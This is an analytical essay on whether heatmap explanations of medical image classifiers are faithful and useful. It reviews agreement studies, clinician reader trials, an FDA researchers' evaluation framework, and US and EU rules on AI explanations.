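The paper's main result is that Grad-CAM agreed totally or partly with the dermatologists in 93.6% of comparisons, but only 40% were total agreement. Partial agreement is also easy to reach on a three-step scale. If every heatmap got the middle grade, none would be more than one step from the lesion's grade, so total or partial agreement would be 100%. Random grades, with each step equally likely, would match the lesion's grade a third of the time and be within one step of it at least two thirds of the time.

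The first two columns of this table combine the published counts for asymmetry and borders:

| Heatmap | Same grade | At most one step apart | Full colour match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 43% | 92% | 35% |
| LIME | 46% | 91% | 15% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 45% | 89% | 21% |
| Score-CAM | 37% | 84% | 16% |
| Eigen-CAM | 29% | 81% | 38% |
| Random grades | 33% | 67% or more | – |
| Middle grade every time | varies | 100% | – |

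Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and Eigen-CAM are related to Grad-CAM but weight or combine the feature maps differently. The paper's text names Grad-CAM as the best method for colour, with 40% total agreement, but that is its figure for all three criteria together. Eigen-CAM did slightly better on colour, according to the paper's counts. The dermatologists observed that Eigen-CAM tends to highlight a rectangle over the whole lesion, which covers the abnormal colours along with everything else.

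Giavina-Bianchi and colleagues recognise this problem. They also suspect that LIME did well on asymmetry because melanomas and LIME's patchworks of superpixels are both almost never symmetric. The asymmetry grade doesn't depend on location, so a lesion that is darker on the left and a heatmap that is hotter on the right could both get a 2 and count as total agreement.

The network's design also made any heatmap of the classifier likely to land on the lesion, because another network had already extracted the lesion from the image and removed most of the background.

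### What a match or a mismatch can mean

Suppose a pneumonia classifier's heatmap is brightest over the heart, but a radiologist has outlined an opacity in the right lung. The classifier may be using something irrelevant near the heart, or it may be using the opacity and the attribution method may have highlighted the heart's edge because of its high contrast. The radiologist may also have missed a second opacity hidden behind the heart, or the classifier may be using a real sign of pneumonia that no radiologist knows about.

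The overlap would be the same in all four cases. To distinguish the first two, a developer could edit each region and see which edit changes the classifier's output. A second reader or a CT scan might reveal a missed opacity. Confirming an unknown sign would require showing that it also occurs with pneumonia in new patients, preferably at another hospital. None of these checks uses the overlap, though a low overlap could be a reason to run them.

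A match is ambiguous as well, because a heatmap can highlight an opacity for its contrast alone while the classifier relies on a scanner marker. How much a match or mismatch tells a doctor depends on how often the attribution method makes such mistakes. For example, suppose the classifier uses the opacity in 80% of images and a marker in the other 20%. The heatmap highlights the opacity in 70% of the images where the classifier uses it, and in 40% of those where it doesn't. By Bayes' rule,

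$$P(\text{uses opacity} \mid \text{match}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.7}{0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.4} \approx 0.88$$

A mismatch lowers the probability to $0.24/(0.24+0.12) \approx 0.67$. The doctor began at 80%, so neither a match nor a mismatch changes the probability much. Giavina-Bianchi and colleagues suggest that doctors could ignore a prediction when its heatmap highlights a clearly irrelevant region. With these numbers, a doctor who did this would discard two predictions based on the opacity for every one based on the marker. The advice would work better with an attribution method that made fewer mistakes, but overlap with experts' outlines can't show which method that is.

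Clinicians may not trust an AI much more when they agree with its explanation. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* describes an AI that explains its diagnosis by naming features of the lesion. For the 871 images on which the clinicians and the AI agreed about the diagnosis, the researchers correlated the clinicians' trust with the overlap between the features the AI named and those the clinicians had chosen. The rank correlation of 0.087 was statistically significant, but overlap accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the ranks.

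### Clinicians who received biased advice

Sarah Jabbour and several co-workers gave clinicians some wrong AI advice to test whether explanations helped them reject it. Their randomized study, published in *JAMA* in December 2023, involved hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them received AI predictions with explanations and 231 received predictions without. Each participant read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and had to decide whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Two of the nine came without AI, to measure the clinicians' accuracy without it, according to Physician's Weekly (2023).

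Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) summarises a study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over the baseline when they saw an ordinary AI model's predictions and explanations. When the researchers made the model systematically biased, accuracy fell by 11.3 points, or about one extra wrong diagnosis in every nine, and the explanations didn't reduce the harm.

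The gain of 4.4 points is the difference between using AI with explanations and using no AI, so it doesn't show how much the explanations contributed. The comparison for the biased model is more informative because it tests whether people who saw an explanation resisted bad advice better than people who didn't.

This failure is hard to blame on incorrect explanations. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations explicitly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. An auditor would want an explanation of a biased model to do this. The clinicians may not have looked closely, or they may have seen the highlighted bone and assumed that the AI had found something there. A coloured patch over a bone shows only a location, so the clinician has to work out that the model is using bone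 density as a proxy for age. In the dog-breed study by Adebayo and colleagues, people who saw heatmaps didn't reject a bad classifier either.

### Marked regions, similar cases and written reasons

The form of an explanation also affects how readily physicians accept advice. *Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) compared local explanations, which point to an area of the patient's X-ray, with global ones, which show similar images from earlier cases. Of the 220 physicians who took part, 132 were radiologists (Health Imaging, *Are providers too trusting of AI's advice?*) and the others worked in internal or emergency medicine. Each read eight chest X-rays with a simulated AI assistant that diagnosed about as well as experts.

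The type of explanation affected both the physicians' accuracy and their trust, even when they weren't aware of it. Paul Yi, one of the study's senior authors, says in Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* that physicians tended to trust the AI's diagnosis more quickly with local explanations, whether or not the advice was right. This saves time when the advice is right, but the marked area can also make wrong advice more convincing. Heatmaps are local explanations too, though the result may not apply exactly to blurry ones with several hot spots.

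The assistant was simulated, so the marked areas didn't have to come from a classifier. This let the researchers control the advice, but it also means that the physicians responded to the areas as persuasive marks on an image, and the experiment didn't test whether the marks were faithful to a classifier.

*Fool Me Once?* (2024) helps explain when this kind of persuasion does harm. The study compared written and visual explanations, and varied whether the AI's advice was correct and whether the explanation was. Explanations improved people's performance when correct advice came with a correct explanation or wrong advice came with a wrong one. An explanation full of errors could lead people to reject correct advice, and a correct explanation misled people into accepting wrong advice.

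That last result gives reason to doubt that more correct explanations will make diagnosis safer. Suppose an AI calls a pale patch pneumonia when it is a tumour, and the heatmap marks the patch exactly. A doctor who checks the heatmap will find something abnormal there and may take this as confirmation of the diagnosis. Checking the heatmap would protect the doctor from such errors only if it looked strange whenever the diagnosis was wrong, but neither faithfulness nor plausibility requires that.

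Written explanations are now common because language models produce them easily. In *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, radiologists received advice from GPT-4 as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five, or a step-by-step argument, with the model's errors left in. The radiologists did best overall with the step-by-step argument. The formats also differed in how much information they gave about the case, so the steps may have helped as a second opinion without describing how the model reached its answer.

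Interviews with radiologists about software that stages cancer from PET-CT scans suggest that the most trusted explanation isn't always the one that exposes errors. According to *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a display that let radiologists verify individual lesions helped them find local mistakes, but not mistakes in how the software combined the lesions into a stage. A more abstract display lowered their confidence when it exposed errors in the overall decision, but they found it hard to use. They trusted a third display most, because it followed familiar clinical reasoning.

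### What heatmaps add to the classifier's answer

To measure a heatmap's benefit, a reader study needs to compare the classifier's answer with and without the heatmap, because most of the benefit can come from the answer alone. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study that made this comparison with 35 neurosurgeons. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with AI and 88.5% with AI and a SmoothGrad heatmap. The AI added 5.2 points and the heatmap another 0.8, which wasn't statistically significant. With 35 readers, the study could easily have missed a small benefit from the heatmap, but a large one seems unlikely.

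The lung cancer study with the high overlap also reports one of the largest successes for heatmaps. Three radiologists read the 912 CT images without Grad-CAM and then again with it. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, or from about 30 errors to one, and they read about 25% faster. But because the reading with heatmaps always came second, practice or memory of the scans may explain some of the improvement. The paper also doesn't describe a reading with the classifier's answer but no heatmap. Even if the whole improvement came from the heatmaps, they may only have pointed out nodules that the radiologists had overlooked, which detection software can do without explaining a classifier's decision.

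Ud Din and colleagues searched five databases up to November 2025 and found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical image classifiers. They excluded 90 other papers at the last stage because no health professional had evaluated the explanations. In these studies, heatmaps and other attributions often improved clinicians' opinions of the AI, but had less clear effects on decisions and on automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice too readily. Explanations based on similar examples or on named concepts had somewhat better results in several studies. The review rates any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias, which would include both the lung cancer study and the melanoma study with two dermatologists.

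A wider review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, covers explanations of all kinds of medical AI. Of the 13 studies that measured performance, explanations improved it in 5, had no effect in 6 and made it worse in 2. This count gives small and large studies equal weight, so it mainly shows that explanations don't reliably help across settings. In two of the reviewed studies, clinicians trusted the AI less when it explained an incorrect answer. Explanations can therefore expose errors, but the *JAMA* study shows that they don't do so reliably, even when they highlight something irrelevant.

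Clinicians' opinions of a heatmap are an even weaker guide to whether it is correct. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026) showed 47 neurosurgeons a picture from an operation with five kinds of added information. When the surgeons rated how well each kind helped them understand how the AI works, the saliency map had the lowest average, 3.62 on a five-point scale, and a map of the AI's certainty had the highest, 4.18. The surgeons didn't clearly prefer the saliency map to having no explanation. The researchers wanted opinions about the concepts, so they had drawn all the displays in illustration software with made-up values. Such ratings can guide screen design, but the same picture would have received the same rating whichever network it came from.

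### Is usefulness enough?

A clinic manager could argue that it doesn't matter whether a heatmap explains the network correctly, as long as it helps doctors. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials show that patients do better with them. Similarly, if a randomized trial showed that doctors make fewer mistakes with a heatmap, a hospital would have a good reason to use it, even if the explanation were wrong.

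If the readers, patients and classifier resemble those in the hospital, a well-run trial is better evidence of benefit than any theorem about attribution. But average accuracy can improve because an explanation makes doctors agree with the AI more often, whether or not the AI is right.

A trial can show that a heatmap improves doctors' diagnoses even when the heatmap contains no information. For example, suppose an AI judges whether each of 1,000 patients has pneumonia and is right about 900 of them. Without a heatmap, doctors follow its correct advice 80% of the time and its wrong advice 40% of the time, so they get 720 + 60 = 780 diagnoses right. Showing the same blob on every X-ray might make the AI look more impressive and raise both rates by ten percentage points. Doctors would then get 810 + 50 = 860 diagnoses right, a gain of eight percentage points, but they would also accept wrong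 advice for 50 patients instead of 40.

If the rates of following advice stay the same but the AI is right about only 400 of the 1,000 patients, the blob lowers the number of correct diagnoses from 680 to 660. An AI could do this badly in a subgroup, such as patients over 80, without it being visible in the average. Unlike a drug, which has the same ingredients in the trial and in the pharmacy, a classifier can make quite different mistakes in a new hospital, as Zech and colleagues found for pneumonia classifiers.

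A study that includes only correct advice can't detect this problem. In the example above, such a study would find an improvement from 80% to 90% with the blob. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* is a pilot study with this design, and the researchers acknowledge that agreeing with incorrect advice has different implications. Trials should therefore include wrong advice and report accuracy separately for cases where the AI was right and where it was wrong.

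Researchers could also give some doctors a sham heatmap, such as one made for a different patient or by a network with random weights. If the sham improves accuracy as much as the real heatmap does, the real heatmap's content isn't what helps. If the real heatmap does better, its content is useful, but it may still not be a true account of the classifier. For example, an overlay from a separate network trained to outline opacities could beat the sham by helping doctors find them. If a hospital presented this overlay as the explanation of a classifier that relies on a scanner marker, doctors might diagnose more accurately overall and still be wrong about why the classifier gave its answer. They would then have no warning that the classifier might report disease in a patient with healthy lungs because the image came from a portable scanner.

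## What regulators and standards ask of explanations

A reader study can show whether a heatmap improves diagnoses, but it takes up many clinicians' time, and a manufacturer may have a dozen attribution methods to choose from. In January 2026 Lago and colleagues proposed a framework for narrowing the choice, mostly with tests that run on existing images. They work at the FDA, so manufacturers may read their paper as a hint of what the agency will want. The paper includes a disclaimer that it isn't FDA policy, and the American and European rules described below are less specific.

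### Four criteria and a scorecard

The framework has four criteria, in the order in which a manufacturer would test them:

| Criterion | Question | Example of a measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the heatmap stay similar when the image changes slightly? | similarity before and after noise, rotation or a lower radiation dose |
| Plausibility | Does it match what an expert would mark? | overlap with the outline of a lesion |
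| Fidelity (their word for faithfulness) | Does it agree with how the classifier works? | change after scrambling the weights or deleting the highlighted pixels |
| Usefulness | Does it help a clinician with the task? | accuracy or speed with and without the heatmap |

To test fidelity, they also suggest a "white box check", which applies the attribution method to a model whose reasoning is known, such as a decision tree. A method that passes on a tree may still fail on a deep network.

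An explanation's usefulness depends partly on whether clinicians can take it in. Lago and colleagues cite an experiment in which a more elaborate kind of explanation made participants take 140% longer to answer questions, while ordinary heatmaps did not affect their speed. Adding interactive arrows to the elaborate version cut response times by 30% and raised accuracy by 30%.

The manufacturer would report the results on a scorecard. One half would describe the attribution method, its intended users and task, its known failure cases, and the validation design, and the other half would give the scores. A radiologist could learn from the card, for example, that the heatmaps are unreliable for dense breasts, which no heatmap shows by itself.

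Lago and colleagues set no passing thresholds. They want manufacturers to define and justify their own for each application, and expect some to care more about consistency and others about fidelity. This is reasonable because an overlap of 0.5 means something different for a tiny mass than for an enlarged heart. But without a required minimum, a manufacturer could fill in the card honestly and completely for a useless heatmap.

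### Eigen CAM against Ablation CAM

The researchers demonstrated the first three criteria on 150 simulated mammograms from M-SYNTH, half of which contained one mass at a known position. They had trained a Faster R-CNN, a network that locates objects in an image, on fatty breasts with masses of 7 mm radius. It reached an AUC of 1 on fatty breasts, so they tested it with 5 mm masses to make the task harder.

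They compared two relatives of Grad-CAM. Ablation CAM switches off one feature map at a time and weights each map by the relative fall in the score:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{y - y_{-k}}{y}$$

Here $y$ is the score with all the maps and $y_{-k}$ is the score without map $k$. Eigen CAM uses the pattern that accounts for the most variation in the feature maps (their first principal component) and doesn't use the score.

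Suppose one feature map responds to the mass, another responds to the outline of the breast, and the score depends only on the first. Ablation CAM gives the maps weights of 1 and 0, so it highlights the mass. Eigen CAM may well highlight the outline, which covers more pixels. Eigen CAM would return the same heatmap if someone changed the later layers so that the score depended on the outline instead.

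The heatmaps from Ablation CAM and Eigen CAM varied noticeably with radiation dose and rotation, although the network's accuracy stayed stable. One example used a rotation of 50 degrees, far more than a patient would move during a mammogram. Ablation CAM matched the position of the masses significantly better than Eigen CAM. When the researchers masked the hottest part of the heatmap, accuracy fell for Ablation CAM but not for Eigen CAM. They conclude that Ablation CAM has higher fidelity, as one would expect from how the two methods work.

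One of their illustrations of fidelity is less convincing. They masked the hottest area in each of two images, and the network's prediction didn't change. The heatmap hardly changed in one image, which they read as low fidelity, and changed a lot in the other, which they read as higher fidelity. But if the prediction didn't change, the network didn't need the masked area, at least not by itself. A heatmap that only followed bright spots would also change a lot when the brightest spot disappeared.

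The researchers concede that masking can lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to how the network classifies images. Simulated images allow a cleaner comparison because software can produce the same breast with and without the mass.

### Plausibility before fidelity

Lago and colleagues put plausibility before fidelity because an implausible heatmap may not offer meaningful insight, whatever its connection to the model. A serious drawback of this order is that it can exclude faithful methods. For the pneumonia classifier that responds only to a scanner marker, a faithful attribution method highlights the marker and fails the plausibility test before reaching the fidelity test. A method that highlights the lung opacity because of its contrast advances to the fidelity test.

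If the fidelity test works, it rejects this second method too. The manufacturer then has no acceptable heatmap and may blame the attribution methods, even though the problem is in the classifier. If the test doesn't work, doctors receive a heatmap that hides the shortcut.

Comparing explanations with a radiologist's outline can also reject a faithful method when the classifier is only partly flawed. Suppose the classifier relies on the opacity in 80% of images and on a marker in the other 20%. A perfectly faithful method matches the outline in 80% of images, while a method that always highlights the opacity matches it in all of them. If the pass mark is 90%, the faithful method fails and the other passes.

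Lago and colleagues recognize that a faithful heatmap of a flawed classifier can be implausible, and they recommend evaluating plausibility and fidelity independently. That recommendation is hard to reconcile with requiring a method to pass one test before the next.

They order the criteria this way mainly to save effort, since only usefulness requires a new study with clinicians. This justifies putting usefulness last, but not the order of the other three criteria, which can all be tested on existing data. On real patients' images, fidelity may even take less effort to test than plausibility, because it needs no expert outlines.

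It seems better to test a heatmap's fidelity before its plausibility, and to treat a faithful but implausible heatmap as a warning about the classifier. The reverse order could be defended because the framework is for clinicians who use a finished product, and they can do little with a heatmap that keeps highlighting scanner markers. But nobody should be selling such a product, and a faithful heatmap could have shown the manufacturer the problem.

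Testing consistency first carries a milder version of the same risk, because a faithful heatmap of an unstable classifier will also be unstable. The mammogram experiment couldn't reveal either problem because the network had no known flaw and Ablation CAM did better on both plausibility and fidelity. A harder trial would be to add a marker to most of the simulated mammograms with masses, train a network until it relied on the marker, and check which heatmaps passed each stage.

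### FDA guidance on decision support and AI-enabled devices

In the United States, software intended for diagnosis or treatment normally counts as a medical device, but in 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets the exemption. The current version, of 29 January, replaced one issued on 6 January, which in turn superseded guidance from 2022, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

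1. It isn't intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or certain other signals and patterns.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions or makes recommendations to them.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

A chest X-ray classifier analyses a medical image, so it is a device however good its explanations are. A better heatmap can't exempt it, even though the condition about independent review sounds like a legal demand for explanations. The FDA interprets "medical image" broadly, so even a photograph taken for another purpose counts if software analyses it for a medical one.

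In one of the FDA's examples, software uses a radiologist's written findings to draft a report summary with a suggested diagnosis. The agency doesn't intend to enforce the device requirements for this software, but it does oversee software that also analyses the image to produce those findings.

The guidance still shows what the FDA thinks a professional needs to judge a recommendation. It recommends a plain-language account of the intended patients, the required inputs, the development data and the results of clinical studies, including any patient groups in which performance is untested or highly variable. The software should also point out problems with the individual patient's data, such as missing or corrupted values.

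The agency adds that it helps to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient, for instance by matching the patient's data to the criteria in a practice guideline. A doctor can repeat this matching by hand, but a heatmap shows only a location, with no steps to repeat. None of these recommendations includes a test of whether an explanation is correct. They also aren't binding, because "should" in FDA guidance means a suggestion.

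The FDA also considers how much time the professional has. Software for urgent decisions can't meet the condition about independent review, because automation bias increases when there is no time to consider other information. A heatmap on an emergency X-ray would presumably have the same problem.

The exemption can also apply to a program that uses a classifier's output. The FDA generally treats the results of a legally marketed device as medical information, and its example is a note that detection software made twelve annotations. A second program that turned such results into a list of treatment options might qualify for the exemption, but it would have to let the doctor review the basis for those options. The doctor could check every step from the annotations to the treatment options and still not know whether the detection software had responded to a lesion or a scanner marker.

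The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft from January 2025, is more relevant to classifiers themselves. Its 67 pages cover a product's whole life, including risks, data and the user interface (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). The final version was still pending when the FDA drew up its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, which places it on the B-list, behind the highest-priority guidance.

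### The EU AI Act

European law comes closer to a general duty to explain. The AI Act's main transparency rule requires providers to make high-risk systems "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately" (Future of Life Institute, *Article 13*). For a pneumonia classifier, the deployer would typically be a hospital. The instructions for use must also describe, "where applicable", any capabilities that provide information relevant to explaining the output (European Commission, *Article 13*). The stated purpose is to address concerns about opacity and help deployers understand how a system works and what its strengths and limitations are (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 72*).

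Haufe and colleagues cite the transparency rule as an example of the demand for descriptions that people can understand. A manufacturer could read the rule more narrowly and argue that a doctor interpreting a score of 0.88 mainly needs to know what proportion of patients with that score have pneumonia, which the manufacturer can supply from validation data without a heatmap. The words "where applicable" also suggest that a system may have no explanation features.

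If the manufacturer supplies a heatmap, a misleading one would be hard to reconcile with a duty to help hospitals interpret the output. But the article gives no criterion for what makes a heatmap misleading. For the marker classifier, one expert could testify that only the heatmap highlighting the marker is correct, and another that a hospital can't interpret a diagnosis from a heatmap that leaves out the lungs.

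These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act on 8 July 2026 and, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), came into force on 27 July. It changed the dates as follows:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
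| AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The law firm Cobalt notes that systems already on the market by the relevant date must comply only if their design later changes substantially, and that the regulation doesn't define "substantially". A manufacturer who retrains a classifier on new X-rays in 2029 may therefore not know whether the duties apply.

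The Act applies to high-risk medical devices alongside the EU's existing product laws, according to the adopted text from the Council of the EU. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed making the medical device rules the primary framework for such products, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

### DIN SPEC 92001-3 and MAIBAI

Laws often leave technical detail to standards, so a standard would be a natural place to define a correct heatmap. DIN SPEC 92001-3, which the German Institute for Standardization published in August 2023, is a 24-page guide to explainability throughout the life of an AI model, in any field. It offers a basis on which others can formulate requirements, but its scope statement, as given in AI Standards Hub's *DIN SPEC 92001-3* (2023), describes it as "not a requirements specification" and without any implementation requirements. A hospital therefore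 couldn't use it to establish whether a particular heatmap is correct.

Haufe and colleagues also complain that *DIN SPEC 92001-3 Artificial Intelligence* (Olschewski, Bluhm and colleagues, 2023) is relatively abstract and gives no concrete rules for particular uses. Haufe is one of the document's 24 listed authors. Haufe and colleagues criticize guidelines from the World Health Organization and the International Telecommunication Union for the same reason. They also cite the DIN document in support of their own proposal to begin with requirements rather than algorithms.

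MAIBAI is a European research project on how to assess AI systems that detect disease in images. It is part of the European Partnership on Metrology (the science of measurement), under grant 22HLT05. The grant helped fund the paper in which Haufe and colleagues argue for formal definitions of correctness.

That paper does contain a testable criterion, the statistical association property (SAP). On images whose informative pixels are known, anyone can measure how much importance an explanation method gives to the uninformative ones. The SAP comes from earlier work by some of the same authors. It is a necessary but not sufficient condition for a correct explanation, and no manufacturer has to follow it. A standard based on it would have to specify the test images and a limit, such as at most 5% of the importance on uninformative pixels.

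A standard based on the SAP would also conflict with the deletion tests in the FDA researchers' framework, because those tests give higher scores to heatmaps that mark suppressor variables. A manufacturer who had to satisfy both would need to know which kind of correctness takes precedence.

### Validating the classifier instead

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam would prefer that regulators not require explanations. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), they argue that current methods are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous internal and external validation of the classifier as a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations, such as trust and protection against bias.

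Testing the marker classifier at a hospital that prints the marker on every X-ray would show that something was wrong, even without a heatmap. The classifier would give every patient a probability of 0.88, so its AUC would be 0.5, no better than chance. The FDA's recommendations about independent review are fairly close to this reliance on testing in practice, since much of the information the FDA asks for concerns data and clinical studies.

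One reply is that validation can find a shortcut only in data where the shortcut stops working. If a second hospital also used portable scanners mainly for its sickest patients, the marker classifier would do well there too. The validators could compare patients with and without the marker, but only if they already suspected that the classifier relied on it. An explanation might raise that suspicion. This is a good argument for explanations in principle, but a weaker one for current heatmaps, which are poor at exposing shortcuts that nobody is looking for.

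Another limitation of validation is that it describes groups of patients. If a classifier is right 95% of the time, the doctor still doesn't know whether it is wrong about a particular patient. An explanation could help if it looked different for wrong answers, but existing heatmaps don't do this reliably, and a well-calibrated measure of the classifier's uncertainty might work better. Validation also can't replace explanations when researchers want to discover unknown signs of a disease, because they can't tell from a high AUC what the classifier has found.

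Haufe and colleagues are about as critical of current methods as Ghassemi and her co-authors were in 2021, but they ask for methods built to meet a formal requirement. The two positions are largely compatible, because the 2021 argument is about existing methods and doesn't rule out better ones. They disagree in practice about what to require until better methods exist. Requiring explanations now would probably produce many heatmaps that nobody has shown to be correct, but dropping the requirement would remove one incentive to develop better methods.

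Doctors also continue to ask for explanations. The American Medical Association emphasises transparency and explainability in its principles for AI (Lago et al.). If manufacturers respond by displaying heatmaps, validating the classifier alone is not enough, because the heatmap may change what doctors do with a correct answer. Manufacturers would have to test the heatmap as part of the product or remove it.
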